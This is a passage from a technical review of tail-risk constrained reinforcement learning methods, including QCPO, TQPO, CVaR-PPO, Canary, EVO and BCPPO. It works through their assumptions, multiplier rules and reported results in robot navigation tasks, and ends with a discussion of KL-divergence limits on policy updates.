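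- The dynamics are deterministic, so the state and action fix the next state.
- The difference in c̃ between two policies is at most a constant times the largest KL divergence between them in any state.

Under the first three, the weighted relation is wrong by at most ζR/(1 − ζ) per step. Over a whole episode the bound on the quantile is 1/(1 − γ) times as large. For an exponential distribution with mean 5 and costs of 0 or 1 per step, plausible values are R = 0.9 and ζ = 0.09. The bound is then 0.09 per step, which seems small, but with γ = 0.99 it is about 9 for the episode, and the quantile itself is only 11.5. (The proof also applies the third assumption to the density at y, whereas the assumption covers only the density at the quantile.)

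The theorems assume deterministic dynamics, but the assumption is less important than that suggests. Jung and colleagues consider such dynamics typical of real control problems, yet the next goal is chosen at random in three of their four tasks. The distorted policy needs the assumption, because otherwise the weight distorts chance events as well as actions. The sum with the additional cost doesn't seem to need it, because c̃ can depend on the next state and the expectation can average over that state.

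The last assumption is much stronger than continuity, which is how Jung and colleagues describe it. For small changes, the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the change in the policy. If the path between two policies is divided into ten equal steps, each step has about a hundredth of the divergence, so the total permitted change in c̃ is a tenth of what it was. This total shrinks to zero as the steps get smaller, so the assumption, taken literally, implies that c̃ is the same for all policies, which is false for the two routes. A bound proportional to the square root of the divergence would be more realistic, and it would shrink more slowly as the policies move closer together.

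Costs of exactly zero break the first assumption, at least formally. In the experiments of Jung and colleagues, every episode in which the robot touches no obstacle has a total cost of 0, so the distribution function jumps at 0. How much this matters depends on where the quantile is.

If 60% of episodes have zero cost and the other costs are spread smoothly, the 0.9-quantile is far from the jump at zero, and the relation can still hold approximately. If 95% have zero cost, the 0.9-quantile is 0, where the cost distribution has no ordinary density, so the weight is undefined.

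A problem also arises when the quantile is positive but smaller than a single cost. Suppose q(s) is 0.5 and the robot hits an obstacle, at a cost of 1. The total is then certain to exceed the quantile, y is negative, and the density p_{s′}(y) is 0. The weight is then also 0, so the collision adds nothing to the quantile advantage just where it does the most harm. This is probably not rare, because QCPO's critic predicts discounted costs, which can be about a tenth of the undiscounted totals. In states far from any obstacle, the quantile may well be below 1.

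### What QCPO computes

The critic supplies 25 quantiles for each state but no densities, which the weight needs. Jung and colleagues obtain the densities from a Weibull distribution, whose tail is

P(X > x) = exp(−(x/β)^α)

The scale β stretches the distribution, and the shape α sets how fast the tail thins out. This form is motivated by large deviation theory, which describes how quickly the probabilities of extreme outcomes shrink. With α = 1 the distribution is exponential, and with α = 2 its tail falls about as fast as that of a normal distribution. Suppose 10% of episodes cost more than 11.5. Then 1% cost more than 23 if α = 1, but only 0.01% do if α = 2.

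Two small output layers of the shared network predict α and β for each state. The first keeps α between 0 and 4, and the second keeps β positive. Their loss uses the eight highest of the 25 quantiles, at levels 0.70, 0.74, …, 0.98. The u-quantile of a Weibull distribution is β · (−log(1 − u))^(1/α). The loss is half the average squared difference between the logarithms of this formula and the critic's output.

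The loss uses logarithms, so critic outputs close to zero can dominate it. Suppose 80% of episodes have zero cost and the rest have exponential costs with mean 10. The three lowest of the eight quantiles are then 0, and a critic with positive outputs might put them at 0.01. The best-fitting Weibull curve then has a 0.9-quantile of 2.0 and a 0.98-quantile of 120, while the true values are 6.9 and 23. The effect on QCPO is limited because it takes the quantiles from the critic and uses the curve only for the weight. If the scene is the same before and after the step, the weight on a cost of 1 is 1.21 with this poor fit instead of 1.11.

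Sampled weights vary a lot, so QCPO replaces μ with

1 + clip(log μ, −0.5, 0.5)

For μ near 1, log μ is close to μ − 1, so the smoothed weight is close to μ. For other values, the clip keeps the weight between 0.5 and 1.5. This also reduces the problem with small quantiles, because the weight stays at 0.5 as μ approaches 0. A collision whose cost exceeds the whole quantile therefore keeps half its weight, provided the code treats the logarithm of zero as a very negative number.

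The quantile advantage is the smoothed weight times c + γq(s′) − q(s), and the full advantage is

A = A_r − λ · A_q

QCPO uses A in PPO's ordinary clipped surrogate, with ε = 0.1. Reward and quantile share one clipped term, as in the combined form of PPO-Lagrangian. As printed in the paper, the advantages for both reward and cost are one-step estimates, equivalent to generalised advantage estimation with a trace decay of 0, so only the critic's estimates can link an action to a collision many steps later.

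When the target quantile falls between two of the critic's 25 output levels, an implementation has to interpolate or use the Weibull curve. The 0.9-quantile is one of the outputs, but an outage target of 0.2 needs the 0.8-quantile, which lies between the outputs for 0.78 and 0.82.

### A discrepancy in the printed weight

In the theory, the denominator of μ is the density of the current state's cost at q(s). Jung and colleagues' printed formula for the implementation also evaluates a density at q(s), but uses the next state's Weibull parameters. The numerator and denominator are then values of the same density at two points, so the weight no longer reflects the change in risk from one state to the next.

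For example, suppose the robot moves at no cost from a state with shape 1 and scale 5 to a riskier state with shape 1 and scale 6. With u = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the theoretical weight is 1.21 and the printed formula gives 0.99. The printed weights also no longer average to 1.

This may be a slip in the paper or an accurate description of the program, and only the released code can show which version produced the results. The practical difference is probably modest, because the smoothed weight always lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and most of the information about risk is in the quantiles. In the two-route example, the printed formula gives both routes a weight of exactly 1, which is the unweighted version in the table. Anyone reimplementing QCPO should still use the current state's parameters in the denominator, since the theory supports only that version.

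### One step in numbers

Suppose the robot hits an obstacle during a step and incurs a cost of 1. Suppose also that the Weibull parameters are shape 1 and scale 5 both before and after the step, with u = 0.9 and γ = 0.99.

1. The quantile in both states is 5 · log 10 = 11.51.
2. For the total to land on the quantile, the rest of the episode must cost y = (11.51 − 1)/0.99 = 10.62.
3. The density at 10.62 is exp((11.51 − 10.62)/5) = 1.196 times the density at 11.51. Dividing by 0.99 gives a weight of 1.21.
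4. The logarithm of the weight is 0.189, so the smoothed weight is 1.19.
5. The temporal-difference error is 1 + 0.99 × 11.51 − 11.51 = 0.885.
6. The quantile advantage is 1.19 × 0.885 = 1.05.

If the reward advantage is 1.5 and λ = 2, the full advantage is 1.5 − 2 × 1.05 = −0.6, so PPO makes the action less likely.

The table compares this step with a step that has zero cost and with the move into the riskier state. The last column gives the advantage that PPO-Lagrangian would use if its cost critic predicted the correct means.

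| Step | Error | Weight | Smoothed weight | Quantile advantage | Mean-cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 1, scale stays 5 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Cost 0, scale stays 5 | −0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Cost 0, scale rises to 6 | 2.16 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 2.58 | 0.94 |

The two methods give nearly the same advantage for a collision that doesn't change future costs, but they differ on the move into the riskier state. That move is about as bad as one collision by mean cost and two and a half times as bad by the quantile, because the longer tail raises the 0.9-quantile by 2.3 and the mean by only 1. About three quarters of the gap between the two advantages comes from the unweighted error, and the rest comes from the weight.

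QCPO compares every step with the quantile of the cost still to come, without accounting for how much of the limit the episode has already used. If an episode has already reached a cost of 20 and the limit is 15, further collisions can't change whether it counts as an outage. They would not contribute to the exact gradient of the outage probability, but QCPO still penalises them. This is an advantage for most real robots, although it means QCPO optimises the policy for a slightly different goal from the stated one.

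### The multiplier uses real episodes

QCPO adjusts λ without using the critic or the Weibull fit. Jung and colleagues collect 100 episodes, take the empirical quantile q̂ of their total costs, and set

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.1 · (q̂ − d))

For an outage target of 0.1, q̂ is the 90th-lowest of the 100 costs. If q̂ exceeds 15, λ rises, whatever the critic predicts. Errors in the approximations can point the policy in a poor direction, which reduces reward or slows learning, but they don't change the cost level at which λ stops rising. This probably explains why QCPO can work even though its theory is so loose.

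The estimate is slow and noisy. Each batch contains about 12 full episodes, so collecting 100 takes about eight batches, and q̂ must either combine episodes from several policies or use extra data. If the true outage probability is 0.1, the number of outages in 100 episodes has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.

The rule also uses only integral control, like the plain multiplier of PPO-Lagrangian, so λ can overshoot. Li, Ruan and Geng (2024), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an asymmetry that makes overshoot worse when the constraint is on a quantile. Early in training the quantile can be several times the limit, but it can never fall below 0. At a quantile of 60, λ rises by 4.5 in one update, while a policy that never incurs a cost lowers it by only 1.5. λ can therefore stay too high long after a bad start, which makes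 the policy more cautious than the constraint requires.

### The experiments

Jung and colleagues tested QCPO on four navigation tasks based on Safety Gym. The robot earns reward for approaching and reaching a series of goals. In the simplest task, SimpleButtonEnv, the goal alternates between two buttons in fixed positions. DynamicEnv places the hazards and goals at random, and GremlinEnv adds moving obstacles. In DynamicButtonEnv, the robot must press the right button and avoid five others. The cost limit was 15 per episode of up to 1,000 steps, and the outage targets were 0.1 and 0.2. They ran each method ten times, for five million steps per run.

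PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in 30% to 35% of episodes, while QCPO's outage probability settled around its target on all four tasks. These are averages over ten runs, so some runs may have been above the target, even though the constraint is supposed to be an upper bound.

The main baseline for QCPO was WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic, 2021), which limits CVaR. It builds on soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience and often learns faster than PPO. WCSAC met the outage targets on SimpleButtonEnv but missed them on the other three tasks, even though a CVaR limit of 15 is stricter than a quantile limit of 15.

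Jung and colleagues blame the way WCSAC estimates the tail. It learns the mean and variance of the cost and computes CVaR as if the cost were normally distributed. At u = 0.9, this gives the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. A policy with a cost of 16 in 20% of episodes and zero in the rest has a mean cost of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 6.4. The formula gives 14.4, so the policy passes a limit of 15, even though its true CVaR is 16 and its outage probability is twice the target. In the worst case, a policy that passes this test at u = 0.9 has an outage probability of almost 25%, even if the mean and variance are exact.

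To test the explanation, Jung and colleagues replaced WCSAC's normal distribution with a Weibull tail and reran it on DynamicEnv, where it now met both targets. The test covers only one task, but it is the most informative experiment in the paper because it changes one component and removes the failure. It also shows that meeting an outage target on DynamicEnv doesn't require the quantile advantage, since a CVaR method with a better model of the tail met it too.

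The returns are harder to compare. PPO-Lagrangian earned the most on three tasks, as expected, since it took the most risk. On DynamicButtonEnv, WCSAC earned more than PPO-Lagrangian, which Jung and colleagues attribute to WCSAC's stronger base algorithm. They consider only SimpleButtonEnv a fair comparison between QCPO and WCSAC, because both met the targets there. QCPO earned more on that task because its outage probability reached the target, while WCSAC's sometimes stayed below it.

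The experiments omit a simple baseline in which PPO-Lagrangian keeps its ordinary cost advantage but adjusts λ with the quantile of cost over 100 episodes instead of the mean. This variant needs no quantile critic, Weibull fit or density ratio, and its multiplier would also keep rising until the outage target was met. Any extra reward QCPO earned over this baseline would measure what the new advantage contributes. The two advantages ranked the move into a riskier state very differently in the worked example, so a difference in reward is plausible, but the published results can't confirm it.

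Li and colleagues, who propose a rival method that estimates the quantile's gradient from sampled episodes, call QCPO's approximation biased and suggest that it may make policies overcautious and lower their return. It is biased, and for falling densities the weighted relation overestimates the quantile, as they suggest. But λ responds to the quantile of real episodes, so an overestimate in the critic doesn't by itself tighten the limit. If QCPO is overcautious, a poor update direction and a multiplier that falls too slowly are likelier causes.

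## Other tail-risk terms: sampled episodes, moment bounds and critic disagreement

QCPO learns the tail of the cost distribution with a critic and a fitted curve, and both add errors. A more direct approach is to run some episodes, pick out the worst and train the policy to avoid what happened in them. This is difficult for PPO because its batches contain very few bad episodes.

### How few bad episodes a batch contains

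QCPO's batches of 12,000 steps contain about 12 episodes, so the worst 5% amounts to 0.6 of an episode. More than half of the batches contain no episode from the policy's worst 5%. If the outage probability is 5%, the share of outages in a batch has a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points, more than the probability itself. Hou and colleagues trained BCPPO on even smaller batches of 256 or 1,024 steps, so no batch held more than one full-length episode.

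Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, worked out how the noise grows as the outage target gets stricter. They divide the variance of an estimate by the square of its true value. Under some regularity assumptions, this relative variance for N episodes is proportional to

- 1/(pN) for the share of outages, where p is the outage probability
- 1/((1 − u)N) for CVaR
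- 1/(fN) for a limit based on the mean and variance of cost, where f is the share of episodes with any cost at all

The same rates apply to the policy gradients. A higher u therefore makes a CVaR estimate noisier, but not estimates of the mean and variance. The mean and variance lose this advantage when costs are rare. If 95% of episodes have zero cost, f is 0.05, and the mean and variance are about as hard to estimate as the average of the worst 5%.

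### Weighting the worst episodes

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, designed CVaR-PPO, which penalises bad episodes in proportion to how bad they are. It has no separate cost. It limits the low tail of reward: the average return D in the worst 1 − u share of episodes must be at least β. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, that average is the maximum over all numbers η of

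η − E[max(η − D, 0)] / (1 − u)

For example, suppose 18 of 20 episodes return 100 and the other two return 40 and 20. With u = 0.9, the worst tenth of episodes return 30 on average, and the formula gives 30 for any η from 40 to 100.

CVaR-PPO adjusts three things after each batch:

- The threshold η rises if fewer than a share 1 − u of episodes have returns at or below it, and falls if more do.
- The policy update weights each episode by D − λ · max(η − D, 0) / (1 − u).
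- The multiplier λ rises if the estimated tail average is below β, and falls if it is above.

With η = 60 and λ = 0.5, the episode that returned 20 gets an extra weight of −200 and the one that returned 40 gets −100. Each weight applies to every action in its episode, so one bad turn discourages a thousand actions, even though most of them are harmless.

In the published algorithm, PPO's clip applies only to the reward part of the update. The tail part is a plain policy gradient without a probability ratio, so it is strictly valid only for the first gradient step on a batch, and nothing in it limits how far the policy moves. The pseudo-code also reverses the signs of the clipped term and the value update, but the gradients in the main text are correct. The method needs complete episodes but no extra network.

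The floor β is unusual because it moves with the policy. Ying and colleagues set it to the average return of the worst K episodes in the previous batch, and choose K so that these episodes make up a share of the batch larger than 1 − u. If K covers the worst fifth in the example, β is (20 + 40 + 100 + 100)/4 = 65, while the worst tenth averages 30. Unless its worst episodes all have equal returns, an unchanged policy therefore never meets the constraint, and λ keeps rising. If the policy gets worse, the floor drops too. CVaR-PPO thus puts steady pressure on the low tail, but it doesn't enforce a fixed standard of safety.

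Its purpose was robustness to disturbances. Ying and colleagues prove that a change in the dynamics can reduce the return by at most an amount proportional to the gap in value between the best and worst states. The bound is loose, since at γ = 0.99 it allows a loss about as large as the whole gap when 1% of the transition probability shifts. The constraint also affects the gap only indirectly, because it applies to returns from starting states and the gap covers all states.

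Ten policies were trained with each method on each of five simulated robots. CVaR-PPO had a higher average return than PPO on all five, with 183 against 122 on Swimmer and 3,145 against 2,726 on Hopper. On Hopper, the standard deviation across runs was 158 for CVaR-PPO and 886 for PPO. CVaR-PPO kept a clear lead on Swimmer and Hopper when the robots' mass was changed, random noise was added to the observations, or the observations were perturbed adversarially. But it already had higher returns on both robots before these disturbances, so its lead doesn't show that it lost less return because of them. The reported results don't include whether the tail average met the floor.

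To limit cost in this way, one can replace the return with the negative of the cost. PPO can keep its clip if the tail weight is applied to the advantage. Hou and colleagues built such a variant for comparison. Their variant multiplies the ordinary cost advantage by 1/(1 − u), up to a cap, if the episode's cost reaches the u-quantile of the sampled episodes, and by 0 otherwise. The critic can still distinguish the harmful actions in a bad episode from the harmless ones. But with u = 0.95 and 12 episodes, only the episode with the highest cost reaches the quantile (barring ties), so the other 11 contribute nothing to the cost signal.

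Spectral risk measures average all quantiles of the cost, with weights that never decrease from the best episodes to the worst. The mean and CVaR are both special cases, and so is an equal mixture of the two, which is a compromise between them. At u = 0.9, this mixture is 55 for a policy that costs 200 in 5% of episodes and nothing otherwise. It is 14.75 for a policy that costs 20 in 30% of episodes and 5 in the rest. A limit of 15 on the mixture would therefore exclude the first policy, whose high costs are rare, but allow the second, whose smaller costs are frequent, whereas a CVaR limit of 15 would exclude both. In PPO, the cost advantage would be half the ordinary one plus half the tail-weighted one. All 12 episodes would then contribute, though the tail-weighted advantage would be as noisy as before.

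### Counting the episodes above the quantile

An episode with an extreme cost can dominate a CVaR gradient. Tilted quantile policy optimization (TQPO), from Li and colleagues, avoids this by using only whether a cost exceeds the quantile.

Let F(x) be the probability that an episode costs at most x, and f its density. If a small change in the policy raises F at the old quantile by 0.02, and the density there is 0.01 per unit of cost, the quantile falls by about 2. In general,

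∇q = −∇F(q) / f(q)

The numerator is easy to estimate from samples. It is the average over all episodes of the summed gradients of the actions' log-probabilities, with episodes whose cost exceeds q counted as zero. The density is hard to estimate, so TQPO leaves it out. This changes only the length of the quantile's gradient, and λ can make up for the missing factor, but it has to readjust whenever the density changes. If the density falls from 0.02 to 0.005 during training, the correct λ becomes four times as large.

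TQPO puts the result into PPO's clipped loss through the advantage

A = A_r − λ · 1{C > q}

where C is the cost from the current state onwards and q is a running average of the quantiles in successive batches. The paper prints the indicator as C ≤ q, which would penalise the cheaper outcomes. This follows from a sign error in the gradient of F, and it is probably confined to the paper, because a program that favoured costly episodes would hardly have met its limits.

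TQPO needs neither a cost critic nor a fitted curve, and it trained about 10% faster than QCPO. But like CVaR-PPO, it penalises harmless actions along with harmful ones. It also does not solve the data shortage. Li and colleagues define the quantile over the costs that follow each visited state, which turns 12 episodes into 12,000 values, but these values overlap almost completely. Little cost remains near the end of an episode, so this quantile is also generally lower than the quantile of whole-episode costs.

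The "tilt" in the name belongs to the multiplier and leaves the policy gradient unchanged. It addresses the asymmetry that Li and colleagues noticed, in which a quantile far above the limit raises λ quickly while even a perfectly safe policy lowers it slowly. Let G be the share of quantile estimates that are at or below the limit d, and δ a small constant. The step size for λ is

- (G + δ)/(1 + δ) when the quantile is at or above d
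- (1 − G + δ)/(1 + δ) when it is below d

Early in training, G is near 0, so with δ = 0.1 the step size is 0.09 for raising λ and 1 for lowering it. With d = 15, a quantile of 60 raises λ by 4.1, and a quantile of 0 lowers it by 15. As more estimates fall below the limit, the two step sizes approach each other.

Li and colleagues compared TQPO with QCPO on three navigation tasks, with a limit of 15 and five runs per setting. An episode is safe if it stays within the limit.

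| Task | Target | Return, QCPO | Return, TQPO | Safe episodes, QCPO | Safe episodes, TQPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEnv | 90% | 8.6 | 16.1 | 92% | 89% |
| SimpleEnv | 95% | 2.1 | 14.2 | 97% | 95% |
| DynamicEnv | 90% | 10.0 | 14.4 | 91% | 90% |
| DynamicEnv | 95% | 3.5 | 12.5 | 97% | 94% |
| GremlinEnv | 90% | 0.33 | 0.77 | 92% | 90% |
| GremlinEnv | 95% | −1.43 | −0.66 | 94% | 93% |

TQPO earned higher returns than QCPO in every setting. Li and colleagues count it in TQPO's favour that its share of safe episodes was closer to the target, but the target is a minimum, and TQPO fell slightly short of it in three of six settings, compared with one for QCPO. Still, a difference of two or three percentage points in the share of safe episodes is unlikely to explain a return of 14.2 for TQPO against 2.1 for QCPO.

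In the ablation at the 95% target, TQPO without the tilt already earned 10.3 on SimpleEnv, so most of the improvement over QCPO came with the sampled gradient. On DynamicEnv it earned only 5.3, so most of the improvement came from the tilt. QCPO also improved with a tilted multiplier, and any method with a quantile limit could adopt one. The step sizes should adapt, however, because fixed step sizes of 0.2 and 0.8 gave only 92% safe episodes. This is expected, since λ then stops rising when the average excess over the limit is four times the average shortfall below it.

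Li and colleagues also prove that the quantile estimate, the policy and λ converge to the optimal solution if the quantile estimate changes fastest and λ slowest. The proof replaces the clipped loss with the Lagrangian and assumes that the Lagrangian is strictly concave in the policy's weights, which is not generally true of neural networks. It also requires step sizes that shrink towards zero, but the tilted step sizes stay between 0.09 and 1 when δ = 0.1. The theorem therefore supports the general approach more than the program that produced the results.

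### Bounding the tail by the mean and variance

The mean and standard deviation use every episode, and Cantelli's inequality turns them into a bound on the tail. If the cost has mean m and standard deviation σ, then for any t > 0

P(C ≥ m + t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²)

Setting t = d − m and requiring the right-hand side to be at most the outage target 1 − u gives

m + kσ ≤ d, with k = √(u / (1 − u))

The value of k is 3 for an outage target of 10% and 7 for a target of 2%. For a normal distribution, 1.28 would be enough at the 10% target. With d = 15 and a standard deviation of 4, meeting the 10% target requires a mean of at most 3 under Cantelli's inequality, compared with 9.9 under the normal assumption.

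The Cantelli bound is the tightest bound that uses only the mean and variance and holds for all distributions, but enforcing it excludes many policies that would otherwise be permitted. Tangri and Calliess note that every policy that satisfies the Cantelli limit also satisfies the CVaR limit with the same d and u, and therefore the quantile limit.

Their method, Canary (VaR-CPO in an earlier version of the paper), extends the trust-region method CPO and doesn't use PPO's clipped loss. Its cost terms could still go into a PPO advantage. The variance requires the expected square of the total cost, which the method splits into one term per step. Without discounting,

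(c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …)² = the sum over steps of c² + 2yc

where y is the cost so far in the episode. Three collisions at a cost of 1 each contribute 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 9. A second critic learns to predict these squared-cost terms, and the networks must receive y as an input because the same collision is worse later in a costly episode.

Penalising the standard deviation can favour small costs over none. Suppose the mean is 3, the standard deviation is 4 and k = 3, so the policy is exactly at a limit of 15. An episode with total cost X then contributes 0.375X² − 1.25X to the gradient's cost signal. This is 0 for an episode with no collisions, −0.9 for one collision and −1 for two. The policy update therefore favours one or two collisions over none, because they reduce the standard deviation term by more than they raise the mean. This incentive is weak compared with the penalty on a bad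 episode, which is 99 at X = 18. Neither a mean limit nor a CVaR limit creates it.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with an outage target of 2% and 30 runs per method. In EcoAnt, a walking robot has a limited battery. PointGoal is a navigation task with hazards, and IcyLake is a 4 × 4 grid with dangerous squares. The table gives the outage probability over the second half of training, with the return in brackets. CVaR-CPO and CPO are trust-region methods. CVaR-CPO limits CVaR with a critic that predicts the cost distribution, while CPO here limits the share of outages directly.

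| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% (81) | 1.1% (4.0) | 1.6% (0.67) |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% (123) | 1.5% (6.4) | 2.0% (0.93) |
| CPO | 3.0% (203) | 6.0% (12.1) | 4.1% (0.96) |
| CVaR-PPO | 4.8% (48) | 4.5% (7.3) | 35.4% (1.0) |
| PPO | 69.4% (1,321) | 51.2% (69.0) | 30.8% (1.0) |

Only Canary stayed clearly below 2% on all three tasks, and it did so in 87% to 100% of runs. It also earned the lowest return on PointGoal and IcyLake. CVaR-PPO had more outages than unconstrained PPO on IcyLake, and more outages and a lower return than Canary on EcoAnt. The designers of a rival method made this comparison, but CVaR-PPO's poor results are plausible because it multiplies its tail term by 50 at this target.

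Canary kept outages rare on EcoAnt and PointGoal, but every run ended with the Cantelli limit still violated. The median distance from the mean to the limit was 6.1 standard deviations on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, short of the required 7. Outages stayed rare because Cantelli's inequality is so conservative. Tangri and Calliess calculate that assuming a normal distribution instead would underestimate the outage probability by a factor of two million on EcoAnt and thirty thousand on PointGoal.

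### Extrapolating from moderately bad episodes

Another way to cope with scarce data is to fit a curve to moderately bad episodes and extend it to the extremes. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this in their method EVO. A theorem of extreme value theory shows that, for a wide class of distributions, the excess Y over a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

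P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/b)^(−1/ξ)

The scale b sets the typical size of the excess, and a larger shape ξ gives a heavier tail. When ξ is positive, EVO's tail always falls more slowly than QCPO's Weibull tail, so EVO can represent more extreme costs.

EVO uses the mean cost as its threshold. Suppose the mean is 10, 30% of episodes exceed it, and the fit gives b = 5 and ξ = 0.2. The 0.95-quantile is the level that a sixth of those 30% exceed, which is an excess of 10.8 and a total cost of 20.8. EVO then requires

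mean cost + 10.8 ≤ d

During an update, the 10.8 stays fixed and only the predicted mean changes with the policy. EVO's constraint is therefore a mean limit with a safety margin that the method recomputes as the tail changes. The gradient still doesn't distinguish actions that widen the tail from actions that raise the mean by the same amount. In PPO-Lagrangian, the same idea would need only a margin in the rule for λ, with the cost advantage unchanged.

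In this example, about four of 12 episodes would exceed the mean, compared with 0.6 in the worst 5%. The mean is not the high threshold that the theorem assumes, and four points are still few for fitting two parameters, so EVO adds stored samples from earlier policies. It multiplies each old cost by the probability ratio of the new policy to the old one, so a cost of 20 with a ratio of 1.2 becomes 24. Such a ratio normally changes a sample's weight, not its value. Multiplying the cost itself can preserve the average, but the tail then contains costs that never occurred.

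EVO also replays rare samples more often. A sample's priority is the sum of its quantile levels under the Pareto fits for reward and cost. A sample with levels 0.2 and 0.98 has a priority of 1.18, about twice that of one with 0.5 and 0.1. Rare high-cost samples therefore influence training more, but the replay also changes the averages that EVO estimates, unless this is corrected. PPO has no direct equivalent because it discards each batch after use. Like Canary, EVO makes trust-region updates. Gao and colleagues report significantly fewer violations during training than their baselines, with competitive returns.

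### Penalising disagreement between cost critics

BCPPO doesn't estimate the tail at all. Hou and colleagues instead make the policy avoid actions whose expected cost is uncertain. They train five extra critics, each of which predicts the mean future cost of a given action in a given state. The critics start from different random weights, and each randomly skips 20% of the samples. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of their five predictions. The combined advantage is

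norm(A_r) − λ · norm(A_c + βhσ_c)

where norm stands for the usual normalisation over the batch. The factor h comes from a formula for pricing options that Louis Bachelier published in 1900. It gives the expected amount by which a normally distributed quantity exceeds a reference level. BCPPO places that level a fixed number of standard deviations above the critics' mean, so the mean cancels and only σ_c times a constant remains. Despite the three parameters behind it, the penalty therefore has just one adjustable coefficient.

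At the default settings, β is 0.15 and h is 0.0145, so the coefficient is about 0.002. A disagreement of 10 between the critics adds 0.02 to the cost advantage, while a single cost spike in the experiments is 5 or 10. The penalty therefore hardly changes the ranking of actions unless the critics disagree enormously.

Disagreement between the critics measures uncertainty about the mean cost, not the probability of a high cost. If a policy incurs a cost of 200 in 5% of episodes and zero otherwise, five perfectly trained critics all predict 10 at the start of an episode, so their disagreement is zero despite the risk. They may disagree a lot in a harmless region that the robot has rarely visited. They also share one training target, which uses the ordinary cost critic's prediction for the next state, so an error in that prediction biases all five in the same way.

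In tests by Hou and colleagues, disagreement between critics was a moderately good sign of missing data but a poor sign of prediction error. They retrained the critics for 15 finished policies after removing a region from the data, then measured how well disagreement identified that region in new episodes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.75, compared with 0.59 when the same amount of data was removed at random. In another test, it scored 0.52 at identifying the largest prediction errors, hardly better than chance.

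Since λ multiplies the whole cost term, the disagreement penalty vanishes when λ = 0. This happens whenever the average cost has stayed comfortably below its limit, which is also when a rare disaster can go unnoticed. λ was positive in only 14% of policy updates on average. BCPPO compared well with six other methods, but the penalty can hardly explain its performance on Ant, where λ was positive in only 0.1% of updates. Subtracting the penalty outside the λ term would keep it active, and Hou and colleagues suggest a separate constraint for the same purpose.

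**The controller.** BCPPO adjusts λ with a PID-type rule. Let e be the average cost per step minus its limit, and I the sum of past errors. After each batch,

λ ← λ + 0.2e + 0.02I + 0.05 · (change in e)

with λ kept between 0 and 50. Without a safeguard, I can become very negative while the policy is safe. If e is −0.5 for 100 batches, I reaches −50. When e then rises to +0.5, the sum term still outweighs the others, and λ stays at 0 for about 90 more batches. This is integral wind-up. BCPPO's anti-windup rule stops I from changing when λ is at a bound and the error would push it further out, so in this example λ rises in the first unsafe batch.

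The safeguard matters more in BCPPO than in the PID rule of Stooke and colleagues. That rule recomputes λ from the three terms at each update, whereas BCPPO adds the terms to the previous λ, so they accumulate. The first term therefore acts as integral control. The second becomes a sum of sums, which responds even more slowly and makes overshoot more likely.

In their ablations, Hou and colleagues removed one component at a time and trained five runs per variant for 500,000 steps. The tail cost below is the cost per step in the worst of 20 test episodes, averaged over the runs. The return is in brackets.

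| Variant | Button1 | Push1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full BCPPO | 0.41 (16.3) | 0.52 (0.15) |
| No disagreement penalty | 0.36 (15.1) | 0.55 (0.80) |
| Disagreement rewarded | 0.54 (14.3) | 0.84 (0.07) |
| No separate normalisation | 0.23 (17.7) | 0.93 (0.07) |
| No anti-windup | 0.67 (14.4) | 0.55 (0.40) |

Removing the penalty lowered the tail cost on one task and raised it slightly on the other. Both changes are small compared with the differences between runs. Removing the anti-windup rule raised the average tail cost on both tasks and on Hopper, although the runs overlap too much for a firm conclusion. Normalising reward and cost separately helped on Push1 and hurt on Button1. A disagreement penalty 69 times as strong gave lower tail costs on both navigation tasks, so the default coefficient may be too small to test the idea fairly.

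## Keeping each update close to the previous policy

The policy loss uses the old policy's advantages, whether for reward, average cost or a quantile. PPO reuses them for hundreds of gradient steps, and they become less accurate as the new policy moves away from the old one. Clipping discourages large moves but doesn't prevent them. Several methods therefore measure how far the policy has moved, usually by KL divergence, and limit that distance directly.

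### KL divergence

For two distributions p and q over actions, the KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = the average of log(p(a)/q(a)) over actions a drawn from p

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. In the earlier car example, the new policy brakes as often as before but cuts the probability of swerving from 0.25 to one in a million. KL(old‖new) is 2.9 because it averages over the old policy's actions, a quarter of which are swerves that the new policy almost never makes. KL(new‖old) is only 0.35 because it averages over the new policy's actions, which almost never include swerving.

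KL(old‖new) therefore heavily penalises dropping actions that the old policy took, while KL(new‖old) heavily penalises adopting actions that it rarely took. The second seems better suited to safety, since a batch collected with the old policy contains little evidence about the costs of those rare actions. The two divergences are nearly equal when the policy changes only slightly.

Policies for robots usually draw each action from a normal distribution whose mean comes from the network. If the mean moves by m and the standard deviation σ stays the same, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is m²/(2σ²) in either direction. With σ = 0.5 and m = 0.1, it is 0.02. An action z standard deviations from the old mean, with z positive in the direction of the move, then has a probability ratio of exp(0.2z − 0.02).

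| Position of the action | Probability ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations behind the old mean | 0.66 |
| 1 behind | 0.80 |
| At the old mean | 0.98 |
| 1 ahead | 1.20 |
| 2 ahead | 1.46 |
| 3 ahead | 1.79 |

The mean has moved by only a fifth of a standard deviation, yet about 31% of the old policy's actions have ratios outside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. A shift of this size is realistic, since Schulman and colleagues measured a KL divergence of about 0.02 after the first clipped update on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot.

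A KL limit of 0.02 would allow this move, even though some actions have a ratio of 1.46, because those actions are rare and KL divergence averages over all possible actions, including those the agent didn't take. The clip applies the same interval to every sampled action. KL divergence also adds up over independent action dimensions, so if the policy's mean shifts by 0.1 for each of a robot's twelve joints, the total is 0.24.

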